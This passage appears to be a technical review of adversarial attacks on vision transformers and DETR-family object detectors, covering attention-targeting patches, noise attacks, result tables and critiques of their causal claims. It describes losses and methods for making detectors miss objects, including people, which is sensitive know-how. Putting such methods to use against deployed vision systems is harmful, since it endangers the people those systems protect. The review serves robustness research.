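| *Patch-Fool* loss | Yes | 17.5 | 47.8 | 3.2 | 52.9 |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 3.1 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Cross-entropy and class-token loss | Yes | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 13.1 |

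When all three attacks on ViT-B-384 use momentum, *Patch-Fool*'s loss leaves the model with 47.8% accuracy, compared with 13.2% for cross-entropy and 1.9% for cross-entropy combined with Attention-Fool's class-token loss. Without momentum, the latter two leave 31.2% and 13.0%, which is still lower than *Patch-Fool*'s loss with momentum.

This fits the argument that the softmax leaves an objective on the attention weights with too little gradient. But that argument doesn't fully explain why *Patch-Fool*'s loss did worse than plain cross-entropy, since a term with a tiny gradient should do little harm. Interference between the objectives is a more likely reason. The pattern resembles the result in *Patch-Fool*'s own test when the objectives were summed without correction, and Lovisotto and colleagues don't make clear whether they kept the correction.

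Jayasundara and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on DETR in 2026, using faint noise. When they tried to flatten the attention by changing the logits, mAP fell from 42.1 to 0.97. Pursuing the same target through the weights was less effective, but still cut mAP to 7.96.

Adding momentum to plain cross-entropy lowers accuracy on ViT-B-384 from 31.2% to 13.2%, about as much as adding the class-token loss does. On DeiT-B, momentum lowers accuracy by 19 points and the class-token loss by only 2. Some of an ordinary attack's weakness may therefore come from poor optimisation in general and have little to do with attention. The class-token loss still helps after momentum is added, lowering accuracy by about 11 more points on ViT-B-384 and 4 more on DeiT-B.

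These patches don't always fool transformers more easily than CNNs. In Lovisotto and colleagues' tests with momentum, moving the patch from the corner to the centre reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a CNN, from 49.0% to 31.1%. The transformers' accuracy changed much less, and DeiT-B-384 kept 42.3% under the same cross-entropy attack in the centre. *Patch-Fool* reports that a single patch left DeiT-S with 6.25% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 24.00%, but that comparison used only cross-entropy, so the attention loss can't have caused the gap. When pixel changes inside the patch were limited to 8/255, DeiT-S was more accurate, with 66.83% compared with 51.16% for ResNet-50.

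### A corner patch against DETR

For the detection experiment, Lovisotto and colleagues used 100 images from the COCO validation set and four pretrained DETR models. Two have a ResNet-50 backbone (R50) and two have a ResNet-101 (R101). One model in each pair, marked DC5, has a dilated last stage. This doubles the resolution of the token grid in both directions, so the encoder receives at least 2,500 tokens instead of 625.

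They resized each image so its shorter side was 800 pixels and centred the patch on pixel (80, 80), near the top left corner. They tried patches of 64×64, 56×56 and 48×48 pixels, which cover at most 0.64%, 0.49% and 0.36% of the image. The attention loss targeted the one token whose view of the image is centred on the patch. The cross-entropy loss pushed the detector's predictions towards the background class, so it would miss objects. Each attack ran for 1,000 PGD steps, four times as many as on the classifiers.

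A patch can also hide an object just by covering it. To exclude such cases, the researchers ignored every predicted or ground-truth box with more than half its area under the patch, so the results mostly reflect the patch's effect on objects elsewhere in the image.

| Patch size and loss | R50 | DC5-R50 | R101 | DC5-R101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.00 | 54.25 | 54.41 | 56.74 |
| 64×64, cross-entropy | 34.91 | 17.67 | 31.76 | 34.71 |
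| 64×64, both losses | 21.03 | 7.34 | 2.07 | 4.19 |
| 64×64, attention loss only | 29.52 | 15.03 | 2.05 | 10.18 |
| 56×56, cross-entropy | 37.74 | 24.13 | 32.06 | 38.28 |
| 56×56, both losses | 28.19 | 14.68 | 3.30 | 6.82 |
| 56×56, attention loss only | 38.14 | 20.18 | 5.60 | 14.27 |
| 48×48, cross-entropy | 42.08 | 27.69 | 37.89 | 41.32 |
| 48×48, both losses | 34.88 | 18.94 | 9.80 | 17.05 |
| 48×48, attention loss only | 42.19 | 32.60 | 12.85 | 17.55 |

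The clean scores are well above the 42.0 that DETR with a ResNet-50 gets on all 5,000 validation images, so these 100 images are easier. The attacked scores therefore can't be compared directly with results on the full set, although later tables list the 21.0 for R50 beside such results.

Adding the attention loss to cross-entropy lowered mAP by between 7 and 31 points in all twelve combinations of model and patch size. The most extreme result was for R101 with the largest patch, which reduced mAP from 54.41 to 2.07 even though it covers less than 1% of the image and hides almost nothing. The same attack reduced R50's mAP to 21.03.

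Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that for DETR "fooling attention is all you need". Their results support this for the ResNet-101 models, where the attention loss alone beat cross-entropy by 24 to 30 points at every patch size. On R101 with the largest patch, adding cross-entropy to the attention loss gave no further improvement.

On the ResNet-50 models, however, the attention loss alone beat cross-entropy by at most 5.4 points, and sometimes did worse. With the smallest patch, it left R50 at 42.19 and DC5-R50 at 32.60, while cross-entropy left them at 42.08 and 27.69. At 56×56, the attention loss also lowered R50 slightly less than cross-entropy did. With the largest patch, using both losses lowered R50 another 8.5 points below the attention loss alone. So the slogan holds for two of the four models, and for the other two it depends on the size of the patch.

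All four models have the same type of encoder and decoder, so dot-product attention alone can't easily explain the difference between R50 and R101. The backbone is the most obvious possible cause. A ResNet-101 may let the patch produce a more extreme token, which would fit the researchers' guess about large activations, but they don't report measuring them. Training also gave each model different encoder weights, which could matter too.

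The larger token grid gave no consistent protection, even though with four times as many competing tokens, a key needs a logit about 1.4 higher to get the same weight if the other logits are all equal. With both losses and the largest patch, DC5-R50 dropped 47 points and R50 dropped 32. DC5-R50 was also much more vulnerable to the cross-entropy loss alone, so its larger drop may have little to do with attention.

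A stronger output-level baseline might also have closed part of these gaps, including the 30-point gap on R101. On the classifiers, adding momentum alone made the cross-entropy attack far stronger, but the DETR results don't include a comparison with and without momentum. The output-level loss for DETR also uses only the predicted class, without a term for the boxes.

### Restoring the attacked token

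A CNN backbone spreads the influence of a patch over several tokens, so the attack might work through any of them. Lovisotto and colleagues tested this by running the backbone on both the clean and the patched image. In the patched version they replaced the one targeted token with its clean counterpart, left all the others as they were, and passed the result through the rest of DETR. These are the scores for the 64×64 patch before and after the replacement:

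| Model | No attack | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, token restored | Both losses | Both losses, token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 38.96 | 21.03 | 51.85 |
| DC5-R50 | 54.25 | 17.67 | 17.51 | 7.34 | 52.92 |
| R101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 33.35 | 2.07 | 48.85 |
| DC5-R101 | 56.74 | 34.71 | 35.67 | 4.19 | 56.61 |

With both losses, restoring a single token out of 625 or more recovers nearly all of the lost mAP. The largest remaining gap is on R101, which recovers about 89% of its lost mAP and stays 5.6 points below its clean score. With the smaller patches, R101 recovers to within a point of its clean score. The attention loss alone gives similar results.

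For the cross-entropy patches, by contrast, restoring the same token recovers about a fifth of the loss on R50 and almost nothing on the other models, so these patches must do most of their damage through other tokens. The combined attack depends almost entirely on one token, even though it includes cross-entropy.

 The attention loss seems to have changed the route that the whole attack takes through the detector.

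*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to interventions of this kind, uses the term "denoising" for copying a clean internal value into a corrupted run. Denoising shows which values are sufficient to restore normal behaviour. Here it shows that the attack needs the corrupted token, and that the other tokens the patch has altered do little harm without it. To show that the corrupted token is enough to cause the failure by itself, one would have to do the reverse and put it into an otherwise clean image. The appendix reports no such test, so the neighbouring tokens might still contribute when the corrupted token is present.

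The test also can't show whether the attack works by capturing attention or by planting a harmful value at the token. Lovisotto and colleagues describe the replacement as restoring a "key", but they replace the backbone's output at that position, which also restores the token's query, its value and the content that bypasses attention through the residual connection.

Captured attention and a harmful value vector probably work together. Suppose a query spreads its attention equally over 625 tokens, and the attacked token's value vector is ten times as long as a typical one. The attacked token then adds a vector only 10/625, or 1.6%, as long as a typical value vector to the query's output. If the attacker also raises the token's attention weight to 0.9, the added vector is nine times as long as a typical one. On this arithmetic, a harmful value has little effect on other tokens without captured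 attention, and captured attention might do much less damage if the value were harmless.

Lovisotto and colleagues' attention maps show the attacked key receiving large weights in several DETR images. Attention capture is therefore plausibly part of the mechanism, but the maps don't measure how much of the lost mAP it causes. An experimenter could separate the effect of the changed attention weights from that of the changed values by combining the clean image's weights with the attacked image's values, and then the attacked image's weights with the clean image's values.

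A test on classifiers has the same problem. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that adversarial patches draw attention to themselves, and that ViT models become more robust to them when the attention logits are divided by a temperature before the softmax. This flattens the attention weights and rarely reduces accuracy on clean images. The paper treats the improvement as confirmation that attention causes the vulnerability. But flatter weights also reduce how much of the patch's value vector reaches other tokens, so we would expect the improvement whether the patch does harm by drawing attention away from the other tokens or by passing its own content to them.

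### The 2023 sticker study

Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*, also attributed DETR's errors to attention, but with much weaker evidence. They pasted stickers of random size and position onto 128 COCO images and tested DETR alongside two CNN detectors. DETR scored 51.2 mAP, between YOLOv5 at 54.8 and Faster R-CNN at 49.5. They don't report scores for the same images without stickers, so the figures don't show how much the stickers lowered each detector's score.

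Zou and colleagues argue that the sticker draws queries away from the real objects. Their evidence is a diagram of the mechanism and a visualisation of attention on a sticker. In one of their examples, DETR labels the sticker as a person with 96% confidence. A detector that mistakes a sticker for an object would presumably attend to it anyway, so the visualisation is weak evidence of what caused the error.

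They also don't describe optimising the sticker against a detector, and they found that a sticker that overlapped no object didn't affect the other detections. Attention-Fool's patch, by contrast, worked from a corner, where it covered almost nothing. Evidently, an attacker has to optimise a sticker's pixels to make it a sink token, because being conspicuous isn't enough.

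## Patches against deformable attention and the decoder's cross-attention

A patch can become a sink token in DETR because attention computes a logit for every query-key pair. In Deformable DETR, most queries never sample the patch's location. Alam and colleagues therefore attack the sampling offsets, which determine where each query samples. In *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, Wang, Li and colleagues instead train a patch on the original DETR and test it on five newer detectors. They also add an objective for the decoder's cross-attention, which Attention-Fool's DETR attack does not target.

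### Why one sink token is not enough

On an image of 768 by 768 pixels, Deformable DETR's four feature maps hold 12,240 tokens. In each layer, a query samples 16 points in each of eight heads, and each point draws on at most four tokens, so the query can use at most 512 tokens, about 4% of the total. If none of those tokens lies under the patch, changing the attention weights cannot make the query use the patch.

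Moving the sampled points onto the patch is also harder than moving one key in DETR. The offsets are a linear function of the query's features, so adding the same vector to every query's features shifts all the sampled points by the same amount in the same direction, and they don't converge. For the points to meet at one spot, queries on opposite sides of it need offsets in opposite directions. Alam and colleagues explain that the keys a query attends to depend on its own features, with no consistent pattern for the attacker to exploit.

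They tested this with a baseline called "Att", which mostly follows Attention-Fool. It lowered Deformable DETR's average precision from about 50 to 40.5 with patches spread evenly over the image, but only to 49.0 with patches at random positions. They give only the dot-product version of the baseline's loss and don't explain how they adapted it to deformable attention, so some of the baseline's weakness may come from that adaptation.

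### Redirecting the sampled points

Alam and colleagues choose target locations $T_k$ in the image and train a "source" patch to pull the sampled points towards them. The patch minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{in}} = \sum_{l,h}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q,d,k}\left(p_q + \Delta p_{lhqdk} - T_k\right)^2, \qquad L_{\text{att}} = -\sum_{l,h}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q,d,k} A_{lhqdk}$$

Here $l$ and $h$ index layers and heads, $q$ the queries, $d$ the feature maps and $k$ the points sampled on each map. $N$ is the number of terms in the inner sum, and $A$ is a sample's score before the softmax. The first loss is a squared distance, so a point 400 pixels from its target produces ten times as much gradient as a point 40 pixels away.

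The second loss looks much less useful. It rewards raising all 16 scores in a head equally, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The loss can still change the weights as a side effect, but the pointer loss probably causes most of the attack's effect. Once all 16 points lie on the same target, their weights make little difference.

The researchers built four attacks from these losses:

- The inward attack pulls the sampled points towards the targets.
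- The outward attack reverses the sign of the pointer loss and pushes them away.
- The standalone patch pulls the points to itself and also maximises the detector's training loss.
- The collaborative attack uses two kinds of patch. Source patches redirect the points to target patches, whose pixels maximise the training loss.

Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues trained the patches on 360 COCO images and tested them on 40. The patches ranged from 12×12 to 48×48 pixels, and the largest covered less than 0.4% of the image. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (2025), the published version of the work, reports that the collaborative attack reduces average precision to zero.

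The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* lists the scores for two ways of placing the patches:

| Attack | Uses the detector's training loss | Average precision, evenly spread | Average precision, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | about 50 | about 50 |
| Inward | No | 5.5 | 22.1 |
| Outward | No | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| Standalone | Yes | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Collaborative | Yes | 0.1 | 0.3 |

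*Adversarial Attention Deficit* attributes the collaborative attack's effect to a source patch that "magnifies the target patch". In this test, though, the inward attack removed about 44 of the 50 points with no adversarial content at the target, and the outward attack did more damage without creating a sink. Making the queries attend to the wrong places seems to be enough to disrupt detection. Harmful content at the target matters more when the patches are in random positions, where the detector scores about 22 points lower under the collaborative attack than under the inward one.

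The query features that the attacker changes to move the offsets also pass directly to the next layer through the residual connection. Detection might therefore fail mostly because these features are damaged, rather than because the samples are misplaced. Running the attacked image with the clean image's offsets would help to separate these effects. Either one would produce the pattern in *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, whose heatmaps show more points gathering on the target as training proceeds, while average precision falls from 47 to 20 and then to zero.

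### The missing control

Neither the 2023 preprint nor the supplement reports a patch trained on the detector's loss alone, so we don't know how much the pointer losses add to an ordinary patch attack. An ordinary patch of the same size might also reduce average precision to nearly zero.

A table in *Adversarial Attention Deficit* makes it hard to guess the answer from the researchers' other results. They report that noise over the whole image leaves average precision at exactly 50.0, even when each pixel value can change by 32/255, which is visible. Yahn and colleagues, by contrast, report that imperceptible noise makes detection transformers fail. The unchanged precision looks more like the result of a weak attack than of a robust detector. Noise with a total Euclidean length of at most 1 also had no effect in that table, but when spread evenly over a 768×768 colour image, such noise changes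 each value by less than a fifth of one brightness level.

The best evidence that redirection helps comes from MVDeTr, a multi-camera detector. It projects features from seven cameras onto a shared ground plane, and its deformable attention samples points across the camera views. Alam and colleagues measured the attacks' effect with MODA, a score that falls with each missed person and each false detection. With patches in three of the seven views, a standalone 92×92-pixel patch per camera left MODA at 65.7%. A 46×46 source patch with a 32×32 target patch left it at 38.6%, using 37% as many pixels. The Att baseline left it at about 88% for all three patch sizes.

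In another test, they placed target patches in all seven views and varied the number of source patches. MODA was 21.4% with one source patch and zero with four, so the source patches evidently contribute. But the advantage over standalone patches may come partly from having patches in more places. For the same total number of pixels, MODA was 72.6% with standalone patches in one camera's view and 5.8% with them in all seven.

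All these attacks are white-box. The researchers suggest printing the patches on T-shirts but tested them only digitally. In those tests, a single source patch trained for several positions worked about as well as separate ones.

### Tying the patch to the object

Attention-Fool and *Patch-Fool* are designed to draw attention to a patch from the whole image. Wang and colleagues argue that one patch may not suit both tokens on a person and tokens on a wall, because their features are very different. When they trained such a patch, the attention maps changed mostly near it.

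Their Localized Query Attack (LQA) places the patch on the object and considers only the tokens inside the object's box:

$$L_{\text{En}} = \sum_j \sum_i a(x_j^{\text{adv}}, x_i^{\text{obj}})$$

The first argument is a token under the patch and the second is a token in the box. The attacker tries to raise these attention scores. During training, the patch appears at random positions in the box. For testing, the attacker centres it and sets its side to 0.13 times the box's height. If a person's box is 0.4 times as wide as it is tall, the patch covers about 4% of it.

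The published formula leaves two details unclear. Wang and colleagues define $a$ as the query-key product before the softmax but call it an attention weight, so the attack could be acting on values from before or after the softmax. They also define the first argument of $a$ as the query. Read literally, the loss therefore makes the patch attend to the object, but their explanation requires the object's tokens to attend to the patch.

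### Lowering the residual's share in cross-attention

Cross-attention adds image content to what an object query already contains. Wang and colleagues call this existing content the residual, and they found that in DETR, the cross-attention output becomes more similar to it in later decoder layers. The patch acts mainly through the image content, so they expect the patch's influence to weaken as the residual becomes more dominant.

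To measure this, they use a joint attention matrix adapted from machine translation research. For each object query, the matrix lists the contribution of each encoder token, plus the residual as one more entry. They normalise the entries so that each represents a share of the output.

Their decoder loss raises the patch's share of each object query indirectly, by lowering the residual's share. They argue that targeting the patch's share directly isn't practical because each query tends to detect objects in its own part of the image, and the attacker doesn't know in advance which queries will attend to the patch. Suppose the patch contributes 1 unit to a query, the other image tokens 3, and the residual 6, so the patch's share is 10%. If the attack cuts the residual to 2, the patch's share rises to about 17%.

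But the loss doesn't distinguish the patch from the rest of the image. If the attack leaves the residual at 6 and the patch at 1 but increases the other image tokens' contribution from 3 to 9, the residual's share falls from 60% to 37.5%, as intended, but the patch's share also falls, from 10% to about 6%. In DETR's first decoder layer, the residual comes from learned queries that are the same for every image, so the attacker can reduce its share there only by increasing the image's contributions.

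### Transfer to five detectors

Wang and colleagues trained the patch against DETR on the 614 training images of INRIA Person, a pedestrian dataset. They tested it on INRIA's 288 test images and on 1,695 COCO images with people. They measured average precision for the person class, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the labeled box was at least 0.5.

They compared LQA with five other methods. AdvPatch is an output-level baseline that raises the detector's background scores. GNS rescales gradients to improve transfer, PNA blocks the gradients that pass through attention, and T-SEA relies on image augmentation and variations of the source model. The fifth is *Patch-Fool*. The table shows how many points of average precision some of these methods remove on INRIA:

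| Test detector | Clean score | AdvPatch | *Patch-Fool* | GNS | LQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-DETR | 80.87 | 32.74 | 33.75 | 34.41 | 64.38 |
| DAB-DETR | 79.81 | 26.35 | 33.88 | 37.47 | 60.37 |
| Conditional-DETR | 75.04 | 38.29 | 56.30 | 57.26 | 68.53 |
| Deformable DETR | 81.19 | 36.48 | 42.54 | 45.19 | 56.62 |
| DINO | 84.98 | 16.68 | 12.53 | 22.13 | 38.45 |
| Average drop | | 30.11 | 35.76 | 39.29 | 57.67 |

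LQA causes a drop 18.38 percentage points larger than GNS, the second-best method, does, or 47% larger in relative terms. Wang and colleagues write the percentage-point difference as "18.38%".

On COCO, they report an average drop of 33.82 for LQA, 4.97 points more than for GNS. But the five drops they list for LQA are 47.95, 43.35, 36.08, 37.93 and 30.81, which average 39.22 and would make the lead 10.37 points. Either the reported average or one of the five numbers is wrong. LQA causes the largest drop on every detector in both datasets, so its ranking is less doubtful than the size of its lead.

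PNA's result fits poorly with the idea that attacking attention improves transfer. PNA blocks the attention gradients, yet it lowered scores on INRIA by an average of 38.10 points, slightly more than *Patch-Fool*, which targets attention directly. However, *Patch-Fool* did beat the output-level baseline on four of the five detectors.

The ablation on INRIA measures the effect of each LQA loss. Adding the decoder loss to AdvPatch increased the average drop from 30.11 to 34.41 points. Adding the encoder loss alone increased it to 51.98, and adding both increased it to 57.67. The decoder loss, which targets cross-attention, therefore adds about 4 to 6 points, much less than the encoder loss. Wang and colleagues swap the names of the two losses in one sentence, but use them consistently in the equations and the discussion of the ablation.

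### Localisation or loss weights

The gain may depend as much on the loss weights as on localisation. When the encoder, decoder and classification losses each had a weight of 1, the average drop was only 38.41 points, slightly below GNS and 2.65 points above *Patch-Fool*. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger drop of 57.67 points to adaptive weighting, which sets each weight from the ratio of that loss's last two values.

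However, the adaptive weights always add up to 10, while the equal weights add up to 3. Once training settles and the losses change slowly, all three ratios in the formula are close to 1, so each loss gets a weight of about 3.3 and the scheme is nearly equal weighting with larger weights. A fourth term, which penalises rough patches, has a fixed weight of 1 in the full method. If it had the same weight in both runs, the adaptive patch may have performed better largely because the smoothness penalty constrained it less. A run with three equal weights of 3.3 would test this.

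Wang and colleagues also report that LQA increases attention on foreground tokens 4.8 times as much as on background tokens, compared with 1.3 times for *Patch-Fool*. This confirms that the optimiser can focus on the object. But the encoder loss rewards this focus, so the ratio doesn't show that the focus causes the missed detections. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the increase, since gains of 0.048 and 0.01 give the same ratio as gains of 0.48 and 0.1.

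### Transfer without query-key products

The encoders of Deformable DETR and DINO don't compute query-key products, yet LQA lowered their INRIA scores by 56.62 and 38.45 points. The patch can't work there by capturing attention as it might in DETR's encoder, so it must also damage something else, such as the backbone's features. Four of the five test detectors use a ResNet-50 backbone. The fifth, DINO, uses Swin and its score falls the least, but it also differs from the others in other ways.

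Dot-product attention still seems to play some part. LQA removed 30 to 34 more points than AdvPatch from the three detectors that keep dot-product attention in the encoder, and 20 to 22 more from the two with deformable attention. On COCO, its advantage was again larger for the first three, at 15 to 23 points compared with 10 to 13. So perhaps a third of LQA's advantage depends on dot-product attention and the rest transfers without it, though this estimate is very rough because it comes from only five detectors.

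Wang and colleagues trained on a single source model and attacked only people, so their results don't show how well LQA would transfer from a different source or work on cars. They also didn't test CNN detectors. A patch on the object that pushes predictions towards "background" might well fool them too.

### The tablet demonstration

For a physical test, Wang and colleagues displayed the patch on a tablet, filmed the scene with a phone and ran Anchor-DETR and Deformable DETR on the video. They counted only detections with confidence above 0.7. They published a video and four frames for each detector, taken at 1, 4, 9 and 12 seconds, but no success rate.

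A demonstration like this can show that a patch sometimes survives a screen, a lens and a phone's image processing, but not how often. Even if four frames had been independent and picked at random, a patch that works half the time would hide the person from the detector in all four once in 16 tries. Frames from one short video are not independent, and the researchers say that lighting, viewing angle and the display medium affect the attack considerably.

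The test also lacks a control for the tablet itself. The paper reports that the detectors worked under normal conditions, but it doesn't report a trial with an ordinary picture on the same tablet in the same position. A tablet in front of a person hides part of the body, which could lower a detection's confidence from 0.75 to 0.65 and make it count as a miss even without an adversarial pattern.

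## Imperceptible noise that corrupts the encoder's attention

In August 2026, Jayasundara and colleagues attacked attention with faint noise spread over the whole image instead of a visible patch, and without a sink token. The noise pushes the detector's attention towards a pattern that the attacker chose beforehand, and it lowers DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 0.97. The researchers conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself, but their experiments do not establish this.

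### How the attack works

The attacker first runs the detector on the clean image and keeps every predicted box with a confidence above 0.5. The tokens inside these boxes are the object tokens. In each head of a chosen encoder layer (the last one, by default), every object token has a row of attention logits, with one logit per image token. The attacker computes a corrupted version of each row and keeps it fixed for the rest of the attack.

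The loss is the average squared difference between the current logits and the corrupted ones:

$$L(\delta) = \frac{1}{H\,|O|}\sum_{h}\sum_{t \in O}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(z^{h}_{ts}(x+\delta) - z^{*h}_{ts}\right)^2$$

Here $O$ is the set of object tokens, $H$ the number of heads, $S$ the number of tokens and $z^*$ the fixed target. If the boxes cover 30% of a 600-token grid, the loss compares 180 rows of 600 logits in each of eight heads, or 864,000 logits.

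PGD then lowers this loss in ten steps within the usual budget of 8/255. The loss contains no classes or boxes, and the attacker uses the detector's predictions only once, to choose the object tokens. Jayasundara and colleagues don't test how much that choice matters, for example by attacking the rows of all tokens instead.

### Four ways to corrupt a row

They designed four corrupted targets. The table shows each one applied to the row (3, 1, 0, −1) from the first section. The last column gives the attacker's initial squared error, averaged over the row.

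| Target | Logits | Weights | Property destroyed | Starting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean row) | 3, 1, 0, −1 | 0.83, 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 | | |
| Dispersion | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Concentration on a few tokens | 2.75 |
| Re-ranking | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.24, 0.66 | Order of the tokens | 11 |
| Peak-suppression | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.95 | The dominant peak | 9.25 |
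| Permutation (one example) | 0, 3, −1, 1 | 0.04, 0.83, 0.02, 0.11 | Match between weights and tokens | 4.5 |

Dispersion sets every logit to zero, so each query averages all tokens equally and each head gives every object token the same mixture. Re-ranking subtracts each logit from the row's maximum, so the most attended token becomes the least attended. Peak-suppression gives the row's highest logit to the token that had the lowest, and the lowest logit to all the others. Permutation shuffles the logits at random, which preserves the shape of the distribution but assigns the weights to unrelated tokens.

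These targets can be much more alike in a row of 600 tokens than in a row of four. Suppose 20 tokens have a logit of 6 and the other 580 have a logit of 0, so that the 20 hold 93% of the attention. Re-ranking swaps the two logits, which spreads attention almost evenly over the whole image. Peak-suppression gives one token 40% of the attention and spreads the rest evenly. Only permutation keeps attention as concentrated as it was. Real rows may look different, but for rows like this one, re-ranking and uniform attention nearly coincide, although they are two of the four "qualitatively distinct" targets.

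The squared error also counts differences that have no effect on attention. The softmax ignores a constant added to the whole row, so (−5, −7, −8, −9) gives the same weights as (3, 1, 0, −1). But the first row's starting error for dispersion is 54.75, compared with 2.75 for the second, and 96% of the larger error comes from the row's average. An attacker starting from the first row would mostly raise all the logits together, which doesn't change the attention weights but could still harm detection because it requires changing the tokens' features. Jayasundara and colleagues don't give the typical size of the logits, so it's unclear how often this happens.

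### Results by target and by model

They evaluated the attack on all 5,000 COCO validation images. The first comparison covers all four targets on DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone and on DINO with Swin-L:

| Detector | No noise | Random noise | Dispersion | Re-ranking | Peak-suppression | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 2.48 | 2.58 |
| DINO-Swin-L | 56.8 | 56.2 | 4.73 | 1.44 | 1.59 | 9.22 |

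All four targets ruin both detectors' accuracy. Each one reduces DETR-R50 to below 3 mAP, but dispersion and permutation leave DINO-Swin-L above 3 mAP. The claim in the paper's abstract that detection consistently drops below 3 mAP is therefore true for all four targets only on DETR-R50.

The random noise shows that the detectors can tolerate unoptimised pixel changes within the same budget. The comparison slightly favours the attack, because uniform noise within 8 levels moves a colour value by only 4 levels on average, while PGD's signed steps can push many values to the full 8. More importantly, it can't show whether attention is a special target, because any competent white-box attack would do much more damage than random noise.

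Permutation is the weakest target on both detectors, on DETR possibly because the noise can't produce it. All rows share the same keys, so if each row has its own shuffle, a key would have to move towards one query and away from a neighbouring query with nearly the same features. The paper doesn't specify whether the rows share a shuffle. It also shows attention maps but doesn't measure how close the logits came to their targets, so a weak result could mean either that the target does little harm or that the attack never reached it.

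For the second comparison, Jayasundara and colleagues ran dispersion on eight detectors. The last six are all DINO models with different backbones.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Under attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 0.97 | 98% |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 0.93 | 98% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 4.18 | 92% |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.98 | 93% |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 4.73 | 92% |
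| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 5.75 | 90% |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 4.12 | 93% |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 11.56 | 81% |

EVA, with over a billion parameters, is the most robust but still loses four fifths of its score. Attention in the backbone doesn't seem to make much difference, since DINO loses about as much with ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network, as with Swin-L, a transformer.

The DINO models keep somewhat more of their score than the DETR models. With a ResNet-50 backbone, DINO keeps 8.5% of its score and DETR keeps 2.3%. Deformable attention might be the reason, but DINO also reads feature maps at several resolutions and trains differently. Dispersion may also be a poor choice against DINO, since re-ranking did over three points more damage than dispersion to the Swin-L version. The paper doesn't report re-ranking results for the other five backbones.

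### Layers, logits and the size of the noise

Dispersion in any other single layer of DETR-R50 was less effective than in the last:

| Layer attacked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 3.60 | 4.61 | 7.36 | 3.36 | 2.57 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

Jayasundara and colleagues explain that the last layer is the best target because it feeds the decoder directly. Another possible explanation is that the noise also damages the backbone and the first five encoder layers, since it has to act through them to change the logits in layer 6. The gap between attacking the last layer alone and attacking all six together is only 0.06 points. PGD starts from random noise and the paper gives only one score for each setting, so that gap could easily be chance.

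The layer pattern somewhat supports the attention account. Lovisotto and colleagues estimated how much of DETR's gradient passes through the attention weights, and found the smallest values in layers 2 and 3, which are also the hardest layers to attack here. But from layer 3 onwards, both the gradient share and the vulnerability to attack increase with depth, and there are only six layers, so I wouldn't read much into the match.

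The result for layer 1 is harder to explain with that account. The logits there depend only on the backbone's output, the fixed position codes and the learned projections, so the noise can change them only by changing the backbone's output. The layer 1 attack is in effect an attack on backbone features, measured through the query and key projections, and it lowers DETR's mAP to 3.60.

Using logits lowered mAP more than using weights, with both dispersion and re-ranking. Dispersion reduced mAP to 0.97 with logits and 7.96 with weights, while re-ranking reduced it to 1.28 with logits and 7.45 with weights.

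The default noise is also stronger than necessary. Jayasundara and colleagues varied the budget and the number of steps separately on DETR-R50. With a quarter of the budget, which lets a red value of 100 move only to between 98 and 102, mAP still fell below 4.1, the score under Yahn and colleagues' output-level attack at full strength. It also fell below 4.1 with the full budget and five steps instead of ten. DETR's last-layer attention maps become visibly flatter within the first few steps.

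### The version for deformable attention

In DINO, each row has 16 scores, one per sampled point, instead of one logit per token. The attack applies the same four targets to these scores. Dispersion, for example, gives each sampled point a weight of 1/16. The loss does not include the sampling offsets, which were the main target of Alam and colleagues' patches.

Jayasundara and colleagues take the success of this version as evidence that both kinds of attention share the weakness. But flattening 16 weights should do fairly mild damage. If the points stay where they were, the query still samples the same places and averages them equally. A query whose points mostly lie on a bus would still get features of the bus. It would be surprising if this change alone took DINO-Swin-L from 56.8 to 4.73.

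The noise probably moves the sampled points too, since Zhu and colleagues compute the offsets from the same query vector as the scores. The residual connection also carries the changed vector straight to the next layer. The paper plots the sampled points for an example image but doesn't measure how far they moved across the dataset.

In DINO, a linear layer turns each token's 256 features into 128 attention scores, 16 for each of eight heads. Dispersion requires all 128 scores to be zero, which places 128 linear conditions on the token's own features and involves no other token. So although the loss is written in terms of attention, on DINO it is mathematically an attack on features, and its success can't show that attention is weaker than features.

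### Whether attention is the cause

Jayasundara and colleagues argue that because attacks with four different targets all wreck detection, the weakness must lie in the attention structure and not in any one target. They are more cautious in the paper's conclusion, where they leave to future work the fundamental reasons for the weakness and how corrupted attention affects the predictions.

The four targets show that the attack doesn't depend on one particular pattern, but all four are applied to attention. Showing that attention is special would require a test with the same loss, budget and number of steps on some other quantity inside the detector.

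That test matters because the noise can't change attention without changing features. In DETR, the same token supplies the query, the key, the value and the content that bypasses attention. The paper's diagram describes the value vectors as unchanged, which is true of the corrupted target but not of the attacked image. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) argues that a detector's robustness depends heavily on its backbone's, and that earlier work had neglected this. A fragile backbone could explain much of the damage from this attack.

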